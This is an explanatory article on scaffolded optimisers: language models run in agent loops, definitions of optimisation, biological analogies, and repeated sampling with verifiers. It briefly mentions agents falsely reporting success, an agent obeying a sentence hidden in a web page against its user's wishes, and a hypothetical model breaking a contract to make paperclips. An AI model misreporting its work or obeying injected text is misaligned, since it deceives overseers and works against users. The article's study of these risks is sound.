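# Scaffolded optimisers: how external loops change what language models optimise

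## What are a language model, a scaffold and an optimiser?

A scaffolded optimiser is a system that steers towards a target with the help of machinery outside itself. The main examples today use language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A surrounding program calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions described in its output, checks the results and returns them to the model as text. Programmers use coding agents of this kind every day, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A model that fails to fix a bug in one attempt can succeed inside such a loop, because each failed attempt produces an error message that the program includes in the next call. AI safety researchers study the combination because it may steer towards a target far more strongly than the model does alone, and because the target may be in the surrounding program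 rather than in the model.

### One call to a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A single call works much as Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A program sends the model some text, called the prompt. Software converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a short word or a piece of one. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling step picks one, and that token joins the text used to predict the next one. This repeats until the model produces an end token or the output reaches a length limit. Software then converts the tokens back into text, and the call ends. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) summarises this process as a learned function from a context to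 an output.

A bare model answers a prompt once, without tools, outside memory or selection among several answers. It lacks two things that most longer tasks need.

A scaffold can supply a record of earlier calls. Nothing from one call carries over to the next unless somebody sends it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, so a developer who wants a conversation must send the whole history with every request. The guide adds that developers may write the earlier replies in that history themselves instead of using Claude's. Anthropic also offers a trial version of a service that stores the conversation between requests, but it keeps the record on its servers, not in the model.

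A bare model also cannot observe the results of what it writes. It can write a program, but it cannot run the program to find out whether it crashes. Even a model with tools "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The model emits a structured request, other software performs the operation, and the outcome comes back as text.

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long train of thought, with trials and corrections, before it answers, all within one call. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 generates 32 output tokens for a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", although the visible answer is a single letter.

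### The program around the model

The scaffold is the program that supplies what the bare model lacks. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, calls the term fuzzy and defines it as code built around a language model to extend its abilities. This definition normally excludes changes to the model itself, such as further training. A footnote there gives a broader definition, which covers any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. Many engineers say "harness" instead, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces "harness" from the tack of a draught horse to the scripts that run software tests, and then to the suites that grade language models after the fact. Unlike those suites, a scaffold as discussed here operates during the task.

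An analogy from 2023 compares the scaffolded model (the model and its scaffold together) to a computer that operates on text instead of bits. Projects such as AutoGPT had just shown how little code it takes to put GPT-4 in a loop. In the analogy, the language model is the processor, mapping strings to strings. The context, meaning the text in front of the model during one call, is the working memory. A database that the scaffold can search is the disk, and the rules for choosing what to fetch from it are the memory controller. Tools that reach the outside world are the drivers. The scaffold's own code is the program. It determines which calls happen, in what order, and what each one receives. Such a program need not be an agent that chooses actions. It can, for example, split a book into chapters, call the model to summarise each one, and call it again to summarise the summaries.

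The analogy's main limit is that a model's basic operation is less well defined and less reliable than a processor's. A processor adding two numbers gives the one right answer every time, whereas a request to summarise a text has many acceptable answers and no agreed standard for choosing the best. The quality of the summary varies widely between models, and between prompts given to the same model. Even with sampling randomness set to zero, the same prompt can yield different text because of the way graphics chips order their arithmetic. Programmers can build many layers of software on a processor because they can trust every layer beneath. In a chain of a hundred model calls, each right 99 times in 100, all the calls are right only about 37 times in 100 if the errors are independent and nothing catches them. Models have become much more reliable since 2023, but errors still accumulate in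 longer chains, which is why so much scaffold code exists to check results.

A second difference, which matters for predicting what such a system will do, is that instructions and data in a prompt are both just text. Conventions separate them, such as a reserved place for the developer's instructions, but a document fetched from disk can contain sentences that act as commands to the model.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. It divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what enters its context, the control loop, the actions open to it, stored state, and verification. The survey treats the model and harness as one object because the model does not determine which observations are available, which actions are permitted, or how failures are detected. Changing the harness, or scaffold,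 can therefore change what the system does even when the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* makes this point about updates to coding agents.

### The loop

Most agents run on the same short piece of control flow:

```
context = instructions + task
repeat at most N times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
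    result = run(the tool call)
    context = context + result
return "step limit reached"
```

Take a small repair job. A file holds a function that should return the median of a list, and a test script fails:

```
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The task text reads "the tests for median fail; fix the function". The model's first output is a request to read the file, and the scaffold appends the two lines above to the context. The second output is a request to run the tests. The script stops at its first failure, reporting that the function returned 1 instead of 2 for the list 3, 1, 2. With that message in the context, the third output is an edit that sorts the list before taking the middle element. The fourth is a request to run the tests again. The first case now passes, but the function returns 3 instead of 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4. The fifth output edits the function to average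 the two middle elements when the list has an even length. The sixth is a request to run the tests again, and they pass. The seventh contains no tool call, only a sentence reporting the repair, and the loop ends.

A strong current model would probably spot both faults on reading the file and fix them in one edit. A program of a hundred thousand lines can't be handled in a single reading, so the model needs many more passes. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. Because the model keeps no record between calls, each call must resend the earlier context. If every pass adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send about five million. Bolin describes this traffic as growing with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI keeps the growth in computation closer to linear by reusing work on the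 unchanged part of the prompt, and when the context grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

The nine lines of pseudocode leave out much that working systems need. De Macedo gives four conditions for a harness: a loop, tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. Without the loop, he writes, the system "answers once and stops". The pseudocode has a loop, tools and a step limit, which is a crude control, but it does not actively manage the context, because it appends everything without selecting what to keep. Li (2026), in *From Prompt to Harness*, follows one request through a small coding agent. The scaffold checks each proposed call before running it. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the environment does not change, but the scaffold adds a notice of the rejection to the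 context, so the next output can take it into account. An edit that has reached the disk remains even if the agent crashes before saving its record. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same loop and stopping rule for robots, and restricts the model to one tool call per turn because the results of physical actions are hard to predict.

The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, whether or not the task is finished. In the repair job, the loop would also have stopped if the sixth call had produced a closing sentence instead of a test run. De Macedo describes an agent reporting a success that never happened as the failure that motivates the field, and recommends using ordinary code to establish the state of the files rather than relying on the model's report.

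This form of the loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In the standard setup, an agent at step *t* has a context *c_t*, made up of all observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*). *ReAct* enlarges the set of actions. Besides acting on the environment, the model may produce a "thought", which is free text that is added to the context and has no outside effect. A thought might split a question into parts or note that a search found nothing. The task ends when the model takes a special action, finish, or reaches a cap of five or seven steps.

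With PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, the loop scored 60.9 per cent on checking claims against Wikipedia, compared with 56.3 for written reasoning without any actions. On questions that require combining several articles, it did slightly worse, scoring 27.4 per cent compared with 29.4. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of the failures on those questions by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures of pure reasoning and none of the loop's. Of the loop's failures, 23 per cent came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47 per cent from reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action endlessly.

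*ReAct* also reported large improvements on household tasks in a text-based game, but the interleaved thoughts may not have caused the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance there to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the tasks to be solved, and found that small changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, hurt the results. That criticism applies to how older models are prompted, not to the loop itself, and developers now train models to use tools instead of relying on a few examples in the prompt.

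### What makes something an optimiser

The repair loop seems to aim at something in a way that a single answer does not, but it is hard to define the difference precisely. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a short 2018 essay by Filan, argues that a system does not optimise a quantity just because the quantity would be much lower without it. Otherwise, a bottle cap would count as optimising the amount of water in the bottle, and Filan's liver would count as optimising his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a liver.

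*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by how the whole system changes over time. Let *B* be a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, and let *T* be a much smaller set inside it, the target set. The system is an optimising system if it tends to move from anywhere in *B* into *T*, and still tends towards the same *T* when something disturbs it on the way. The second condition is useful in practice because it directs attention to which disturbances the system can absorb. It is arguably redundant, since a disturbance that leaves the system inside *B* only gives it a new starting point.

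A ball in a valley passes the test. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target is the lowest point. If you push the ball halfway down, it still ends up at the bottom. But it passes only weakly, because a low fence across the slope would stop it, and so would reshaping it into a cube. Flint compares it with a ball moved by a robot whose job is to get it to the bottom, and which lifts it over the fence. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, measured by the range of disturbances after which the system still reaches its target.

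A thermostat is a better example of an optimising system than the ball. The system is the house, the heater and the thermostat together, and the target set is indoor temperatures within a degree of the setting. A cold house warms up to the target. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature drops, the heater comes on, and the house returns to the target. Like every basin, this one has an edge, and the heater cannot keep up if all the windows are left open in a hard frost. The system also has two properties that Flint singles out and the ball lacks. The first is duality, which means that one can tell the part that does the work (sensor, switch, heater) from the part it works on (the air). The second is retargetability, which means that a slight turn of the dial gives a system that is just as robust but heads for a different temperature.

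The bottle cap doesn't meet Flint's definition of an optimising system. Its supposed target, the set of arrangements with all the water inside, is no smaller than the set it starts from, so nothing moves from a larger set to a smaller one. Also, if a molecule gets out, nothing tends to bring it back. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. The person and the economy together form an optimising system that would stop without the liver, but he sees no general way to single out one part as the optimiser.

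His clearest example for present purposes is a program a few lines long that computes the square root of two. It begins with a guess *x*, measures the slope of (*x*² − 2)² at that point, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. Overwrite the guess while the program is running and the next step starts to correct the error; the final answer comes out the same. Most software would crash or give a wrong result. (The basin is narrower than Flint states, as a little arithmetic shows. From zero, where the slope is zero, the program stops at once; from −1 it settles on minus the square root of two; from 100, with his step size, it flies off towards infinity.)

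The repair job has the same structure. Its target set is the versions of the file that pass the tests, and its basin is all the versions from which this model, with these tools and this step limit, can reach that set. Suppose a colleague deletes the sorting line just after the fifth call. The tests fail on the sixth call, the failure message enters the context, and the next output is likely to restore the line. If a bare model had written the corrected function in a single call, the deletion would have stood. A bare model's answer also depends heavily on its starting point, since a different prompt can lead to a completely different answer. The contrast is not absolute, because a reasoning model corrects some of its own mistakes within a single call, and the loop repairs nothing once it has stopped. Flint allows for the loop stopping by suggesting that one may define an optimising system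 over a limited period.

The repair loop is also highly retargetable. Changing the test script, or one sentence of the task, makes the same model and code work towards a different file.

Flint's definition also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how the system is described. Adding enough irrelevant variables that the dynamics always reset to zero can make the basin as large as one likes while the target stays the same size, so a weak system looks powerful. The definition therefore needs a reasonable description of the system, and there is no formula for choosing one.

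Others want a definition based on a system's internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues, in a 2019 paper that *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes, reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within it. Neither the ball nor the thermostat meets this definition. Filan also leans towards an internal definition, because he would like to tell whether an algorithm optimises by inspecting it before anyone runs it, but in a later review of his essay he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had produced such a definition. The behavioural definition is easier to apply to scaffolded models, because an outsider can disturb the files and watch what happens, whereas any internal search takes place partly in readable code and partly in a network that researchers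 understand poorly.

### Counting optimisation in bits

Flint's test helps to decide whether a system optimises. A measure of how much came earlier, from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs two ingredients: a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of the optimiser. Let *p* be the probability, under the reference distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one the system reached. The optimisation strength is then

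strength in bits = log₂(1/*p*).

A result in the best 1/1,024 of the reference distribution counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A one-in-a-million result counts as 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable, since real optimisation often produces results that would be extremely improbable by chance. Yudkowsky's example is how many times you would have to shuffle letters at random to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

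Both ingredients are choices, and the measured optimisation power depends on them. If the valley is divided into 1,024 patches of equal area and the ball comes to rest in the lowest, that counts as 10 bits relative to a ball placed at random, but zero relative to what balls normally do in valleys. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this objection, asking what counts as a "random try". *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 comparison of several proposed measures, responds by including the reference distribution in the set-up as an explicit default, which is what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

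For the repaired program, the number of bits depends heavily on the reference. If the corrected lines run to 60 characters and the reference is random typing on a keyboard with 95 symbols, there are about 2³⁹⁴ possible strings of that length. Even if a billion billion of them passed the tests, a passing one would count for about 334 bits. If the reference is instead the model's own first attempts, and one in four passes, the same corrected lines count for 2 bits.

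The ranking matters just as much, because changing it can change the score of the same file. Suppose 256 of 1,024 equally likely first attempts pass. If the ranking only separates passes from failures, a passing repair ties with 255 others and scores 2 bits. If it also places faster passing repairs higher, and this one is the fastest, only one outcome in 1,024 is as good and the repair scores 10 bits. If the attempts are instead ranked by how easily a colleague can read the code, the same repair may come 512th and score 1 bit.

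Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems, and offers it as a standard to reason by. He also warns against inferring an optimiser from every improbable result. Thirty heads in a row score 30 bits against a fair coin, but if the coin has two heads, "the coin always comes up heads" fully explains the result without reference to aims. Flint's test helps here because it requires recovery from disturbance as well as a surprising outcome.

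Readers of the 2008 essay complained that the measure ignores effort. It has no term for the number of trials, so a system that reaches a result in one call gets the same score as a system that needs ten thousand. Anyone comparing scaffolds therefore has to report the number of calls alongside the bits. The measure's dependence on a reference distribution, however, can be useful. If the reference is the bare model's distribution of answers to the same task, the bits exclude what the model's training contributes and count only what the loop adds.

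## What is a scaffolded optimiser?

Counting only the bits that a loop adds assumes a boundary between the model and the machinery around it. The term "scaffolded optimiser" assumes one too, but people draw it in two different places. Engineers picture a capable model with a supporting program around it. In the older sense, from evolutionary biology, the scaffolded thing is the one with too little machinery of its own, such as a virus, so a language model can be the scaffold.

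### Three kinds of reproducer

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, asked what should count as reproduction in evolutionary theory. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits in two, we could say that the herd has reproduced or that only the buffalo have. If only the buffalo have, it is unclear why a human birth should count as more than cells reproducing and ending up in a certain arrangement. Godfrey-Smith counts a wide range of processes as reproduction and sorts the things that reproduce into three idealised classes: simple, collective and scaffolded.

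A simple reproducer copies itself using its own machinery, though it takes in energy and raw materials from outside. *Replication and Reproduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), which quotes Godfrey-Smith's definitions, gives the example of a bacterial cell.

A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, largely using their own resources. A human body is one, since muscle cells make more muscle cells and the whole body can produce another body. Not every group of reproducing things qualifies. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* contrasts the body with the inhabitants of a city, who have children individually but do not together produce another community. The body's cells lost the ability to live alone as they evolved, and they now work together in ways that produce more bodies.

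A scaffolded reproducer depends on something else to copy it. A chromosome is an example, because the dividing cell does the copying. A virus is another, though it can bring some of the machinery itself. When a retrovirus such as HIV infects a cell, an enzyme it carries copies its RNA into DNA, which becomes part of the cell's DNA. The cell later transcribes that stretch back into RNA and makes the proteins for new viral coats. The old virus determines the form of the new one but, except for accidents of recycling, supplies none of its matter.

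Another philosopher, Griesemer, had required parents to contribute some of their own material to their offspring. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement because retroviruses evolve without meeting it. Griesemer returned to the dispute in *Scaffolded Development* (2013). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks Godfrey-Smith read him too strictly, since his main concern was that parents cause their offspring. Godfrey-Smith does concede that these odd reproducers can exist only because other things reproduce differently. Viruses, for example, could not reproduce in a world without cells. This point is more useful for understanding optimisers than the dispute itself.

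The machinery that does the copying is easy to forget. The encyclopedia compares it to a photocopier, because people care about the text on the sheet and not the machine, "even if it does all the work".

The classes have no sharp boundaries. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that carry out respiration, descend from free-living bacteria. They have since lost most of their genes to the cell's nucleus, but they still multiply on a partly independent schedule. Godfrey-Smith places them at various points between simple and scaffolded.

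### From reproducers to optimisers

An unsigned and undated web note, *A taxanomy of strong optimzers; and "scaffolded optimizers"* [sic], applies the idea to optimisation. It starts from Flint's definition of an optimising system and describes scaffolded optimisers, one of several kinds, as those that "optimize by making use of external machinery". Its examples are economic structures, such as markets, firms and money, and cultural ones, such as media and language, but not programs built around language models.

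Suppose a doctor wants to reduce deaths from malaria in a district. Alone, the doctor could hang a few dozen bed nets, but with money the doctor can buy a hundred thousand nets from manufacturers, hire a haulage firm to deliver them, and explain on local radio how to use them. If floods close the main road, the haulage firm finds another route without knowing anything about malaria. The doctor sets the target, but most of the work is done by organisations that the doctor didn't build and couldn't run.

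This definition is too broad, and the note sets no limit on it. People use language for nearly everything they do together, so nearly every human project would count as a scaffolded optimiser.

The paper also traces the word "scaffolded" one step further back. Godfrey-Smith drew on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's idea of scaffolded learning (2003), which means learning with the support of instructions, artefacts and a deliberately shaped environment. For example, a child is a scaffolded learner when they learn to add using a tray of beads and exercises that a teacher has put in order of difficulty. The ability belongs to the child, who may one day add without the beads, whereas a virus always needs a cell to reproduce. Both of the meanings of "scaffolded" that now cause confusion therefore come from the word's earlier uses, and the engineers' usage is closer to Sterelny's learner than to Godfrey-Smith's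 virus.

Bagiński's short post *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (March 2026) starts with the virus, a scaffolded reproducer, which relies on reproductive machinery that is not its own. By analogy, a scaffolded agent is an entity that achieves its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that is not its own.

Bagiński considers the objection that a person who uses a hammer, a car or a laptop also achieves goals with outside help, and so might be a scaffolded agent too. Bagiński answers "Maybe. Kinda?", but gives a reason for treating the cases differently. A person has dexterous hands and a brain that can work out how to find a hammer and what to do with it. A natural boundary around the person includes these flexible interfaces, which let the same person use many tools for many goals. A virus has no such interfaces. It drifts until it meets the membrane of a suitable cell,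 and it fits only membranes of that kind.

The reply works for the hammer, but the definition already excludes it, because a hammer does no steering and so is not agentic machinery. A taxi is a harder case. The passenger supplies a destination, and the driver plans the route and avoids the roadworks. During the ride, the passenger relies on somebody else's agency, as the definition requires. But the passenger also has hands, a brain and a phone with a map on it, and could get out and walk. Judged by these flexible interfaces, the passenger is not scaffolded. The case suggests that the word "only" is important to the definition, because a scaffolded agent must have no other way to reach its goal.

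In Bagiński's second picture, some agents have a "goal-shaped hole", meaning that they wait for a specification of what to do and then do it. The counterpart is a scaffolded agent, which consists of a goal with some parts missing and whatever lets it hook on to machinery that will pursue it. An addressed letter is a fair everyday model. It cannot move by itself, but its address and stamp are the hooks, and once it is in a postbox, the postal service takes it to a particular door. It will usually arrive from any postbox in the country, even if a sorting office closes on the way, and the same postal service would take it to a different door if the address were different.

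It would be strange to call a letter an agent, and Bagiński has the same doubt about scaffolded agents in general, because being "scaffolded" means lacking much of what makes an agent complete. The post therefore suggests a less committal term, "(scaffolded) optimizer", for something that reaches a goal despite obstacles within some tolerable range. This is close to Flint's definition, where the basin of attraction corresponds to that range.

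The weaker term also fits Godfrey-Smith's own views better. He distrusts talk of genes as agents with agendas. Dennett complains about this in a 2011 set of reviews by himself, Sterelny and Queller, with replies by Godfrey-Smith. Dennett finds such talk useful for prediction and points out that Godfrey-Smith slips into it himself, for example when he writes of activities that a higher level suppresses. Godfrey-Smith prefers to ask what would happen to a certain mutation if it appeared in a certain population, without invoking a beneficiary. The same method works for a goal written as text. One can change the text and observe where the system ends up, without supposing that the text wants anything.

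### Which part depends on which

Engineers see the language model as the thing the scaffold supports. The model has the ability, and the surrounding program gives it memory, tools and a chance to try again. In Bagiński's reading, the model is instead what supports the goal. It is a "cognitive engine" that powers the agent, providing the machinery that the goal lacks.

A scaffolded optimiser needs both the program and the model. Without the program, the model writes one answer and stops. If the model is removed, the program returns an error and nothing acts on the goal written in the file. The two readings still lead to different conclusions about particular cases.

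**A virus** fits Bagiński's reading, which started from viruses, but not the engineers' reading. In an infected cell, the capable part is the cell's own copying machinery. The virus doesn't support that machinery, and the cell would do better without the virus. It is less clear whether a virus is an optimiser. A single particle drifts without correcting anything. A population of viruses in a host comes closer to passing Flint's test, because if a drug kills half of them, the rest can restore the numbers.

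A dairy company might exist to deliver milk to every house in a town. On the engineers' reading, the clerk in the office corresponds to the model, and the order book, checklist and weekly audit are the scaffold that lets a fallible person keep track of four thousand households. On Bagiński's reading, the scaffolded thing is the dairy's purpose, and the clerk is part of the machinery. The milk still arrives even if every employee leaves over thirty years. But neither reading captures that employees are complete agents with their own goals. In that respect a company is more like a collective reproducer than a scaffolded one, though the collective is loose, since a clerk who resigns does not die as a cell cut out of a body would. In the web note, firms are instead the machinery through which some other optimiser works.

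Suppose somebody types "make as many paperclips as possible" into an agent that can place orders and rent machines. The instruction echoes a well-known thought experiment about an AI that converts everything it can reach into paperclips. An engineer would call the model the scaffolded thing and the sentence its input, whereas Bagiński considers the sentence the scaffolded thing, filling a place in the agent suited to it. Bagiński's reading fits better here, because the system would still pursue paperclips if the model were replaced with another of similar ability, but would pursue staples if one word of the instruction were changed. The model's training also affects what the system does, however, since one model might refuse to break a contract to make more paperclips and another might not.

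The comparison with a virus is loose in one respect, because developers train models to follow instructions, but cells did not evolve to serve viruses. A much closer match is a sentence hidden in a web page that an agent reads and obeys against its user's wishes. The sentence enters a host that was doing something else and redirects its machinery.

**A reasoning model.** The two readings differ completely here. A reasoning model tries, checks and corrects within one call, so an engineer would call it unscaffolded when it answers without tools. For Bagiński, nothing important has changed, because the question in the prompt still has no machinery of its own and the model still does nothing until it is given one. The engineer's verdict also depends on what counts as the model, since the sampling step that picks each token is ordinary code outside the network and already forms a small loop with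 it. Most people reasonably count this code as part of the model, because no language model writes a sentence without it.

### A working definition

From here on, a scaffolded optimiser is an optimiser that depends on machinery outside itself to reach its target. We use "optimiser" in Flint's behavioural sense, so a system can qualify without searching internally or representing a goal.

Taken literally, the definition is hard to apply. If the optimiser includes the scaffold, no machinery is left outside it, but if it excludes the scaffold, what remains may be too weak to count as an optimiser. Naming both a part and a whole solves this. The whole passes Flint's test, while the part on its own fails it or passes much more weakly. For language models, the part is the model and the whole is the scaffolded model, as in engineering usage. Bagiński's choice of the goal as the part is better for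 asking where the target comes from, but anyone who uses it should say so, because the same sentence about "the scaffold" would otherwise mean the opposite.

The definition leaves open how much dependence is enough. If an agent fixes 19 of 20 bugs when it can run the tests and 18 when it cannot, it barely depends on running them. If it fixes only 3 when it cannot, it depends heavily on running them. There is no natural threshold between these cases, and results on short tasks may not hold for long ones.

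The word "machinery" is also imprecise. Godfrey-Smith's simple reproducers still count as simple even though they use outside energy and raw materials, so neither electricity nor the file a model is asked to repair should count as scaffolding. A test suite should count, because it helps steer the work by detecting errors. Other things are harder to classify. An old manual that the model reads, for example, might be raw material, or it might contain the procedure that the whole job follows.

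Bagiński's flexible interfaces are also a matter of degree. A model that can use an unfamiliar tool correctly after reading its description has something like the brain in the hammer example, but not the hands, because other software must still carry out every call. Current models are therefore somewhere between the virus and the carpenter, and they have been moving towards the carpenter.

### When a scaffold becomes internal

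Something that needs a scaffold now may not always need one. *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* (Bourrat, 2022) examines how this can happen in biology, as part of the question of how groups of cells became organisms. For natural selection to act on groups, the groups must vary, the variation must affect how well they reproduce, and offspring groups must inherit it. Bourrat calls groups "Darwinian-like" if they have these properties because of something in their surroundings, and "Darwinian" if they have them because of their own internal mechanisms.

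His example of the first kind is a savanna where grass grows in scattered patches and one herd of deer grazes each patch. Predators attack from time to time, and the faster herds survive and leave more offspring. The herds vary, differ in success and pass on their speed, but they exist only because the grass is patchy. If grass covered the whole plain, the deer would presumably spread out and the herds would disappear.

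In an earlier model that Bourrat built with Black and others in 2020, cells live in patches and rarely move between them, and selection acts on whole patches more slowly than the cells reproduce. Groups then evolve traits that look like those of a collective, such as slower cell growth, but the traits last only as long as these outside conditions do. In the 2022 model, Bourrat added a link between how fast cells grow and how readily they disperse. He simulated the cells individually, let the traits evolve under the patchy conditions, and then removed those conditions. With the link, the groups could keep the traits indefinitely without the outside conditions, and small new mutations did not undo the traits.

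Not everyone thinks this last step matters so much. Bourrat reports that the philosopher Ellen Clarke would count a group as an individual even if the mechanisms that hold it together are in the environment, as long as they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable. Bourrat insists on internal mechanisms because they make the group resilient when its surroundings change, and he considers a group more of an individual the wider the range of disturbances it can withstand. Flint uses nearly the same measure for optimising systems.

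For language models, this is only an analogy. A model that finds its mistakes only because a program runs the tests resembles the herd on its patch of grass. A reasoning model that checks its own work inside a single call, after training that rewarded correct answers, resembles the groups in Bourrat's simulation after he removed the patches. If training can absorb scaffolds in this way, being scaffolded is a stage in the development of a given ability, not a fixed trait of the model. In both fields, researchers can test this by removing the support and seeing which behaviour remains. But the mechanisms differ. Bourrat's groups keep their traits because of a particular link between growth and dispersal in an evolving population, while developers adjust a network's weights directly, towards answers they have chosen to reward. His result therefore gives no reason to expect that any particular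 scaffold will become unnecessary.

In *Individuality Through Ecology* (2024), Bourrat and colleagues extended the biological model to cells that alter their own environment, which later becomes the scaffold for multicellular life. A coding agent that rewrites the program around itself would be a rough parallel. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) applies ecological scaffolding to partnerships between people and AI systems, and raises the possibility that the partners might one day replicate as a single unit. That proposal is speculative, and it concerns reproduction more than the pursuit of a target.

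Dependence can also increase with time, as it did for mitochondria, whose ancestors lived on their own. A model trained for long enough inside one scaffold could likewise come to rely on it and do worse in any other.

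## What does an external loop add to a language model?

An external loop can give a language model more attempts, feedback on them, a memory, tools, and help from further model calls. Most working systems combine several of these, so a large gain over the bare model may come from any of them. Removing one part and measuring how much worse the system does is one way to estimate what that part contributes. Designers of more elaborate loops often underestimate how much of the gain comes from the simplest addition, more attempts.

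### More attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success, known as coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 per cent, 100 attempts give 63 per cent and 500 give 99 per cent.

The formula holds for a single problem, but it overestimates coverage if *p* is an average over problems of varying difficulty. If the model solves half of the problems 2 per cent of the time and never solves the other half, the average is 1 per cent, but no number of attempts will solve more than half of the problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, solves problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27 per cent of the time on average. The formula then predicts 96 per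 cent coverage after ten attempts, but the rates for individual problems give 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made repeated sampling popular with *Large Language Monkeys*, which used models of the same generation. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem in mathematics, formal proof and programming. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, each attempt was a full run of an agent with tools. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one run and 56 per cent with 250, while the best single-run system of the time fixed 43 per cent.

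Coverage often followed a regular curve, roughly exp(*ak*ᵇ) for *k* samples, where *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The chance of missing any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but coverage of a set with many very hard problems improves much more slowly, because each tenfold increase in attempts adds only the next-hardest problems. Sampling also cannot help when a model lacks the required ability altogether. Eight Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, probably because they had seen little code in training.

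Extra attempts with a cheaper model can save money, but less reliably now than in 2024. That year, five runs of the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6 per cent compared with 26.7) at about a fifth of the cost. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five cheap reasoning models with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5, counting the cost of every call. On competition mathematics, the best of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent when it wrote three answers and then chose one, while Opus scored 95.0. With the extra calls, Flash cost 17.6 cents per problem at DeepSeek's peak price, compared with 10.3 for Opus, although Flash is cheaper off-peak. On programming, Flash already beat Opus with one attempt, 99 problems to 93, so extra attempts could add almost nothing.

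### Recognising a right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs one answer. On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. To select an answer from the samples, they tried majority voting and a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it cannot find a right answer that appears five times in 10,000.

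Iyengar derives how far an imperfect evaluator can get. Let it accept a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*, and let the system pick at random among the accepted answers. A single attempt is both right and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). After *N* attempts, the chance of handing over a right answer is

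*S* = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it does not depend on the number of attempts.

If the model makes 500 attempts at the problem it solves 1 per cent of the time, it produces on average 5 right answers and 495 wrong ones. An evaluator that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones would then accept 4.5 right answers and almost 25 wrong ones. The system therefore returns a right answer only about 15 per cent of the time, although the attempts include at least one 99 per cent of the time. To raise the 15 per cent to 90, the evaluator would have to accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand, and it would have to be stricter still for a harder problem.

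A system that keeps the highest-scoring answer, instead of a random accepted one, depends on how reliable the evaluator is at the top of its scale, which can vary. In Iyengar's data, one combined scoring method selected the right answer on 86 to 93 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81 per cent for language-model judges. On graduate-level science questions, it reached only about 43 per cent, below a single call to a judge.

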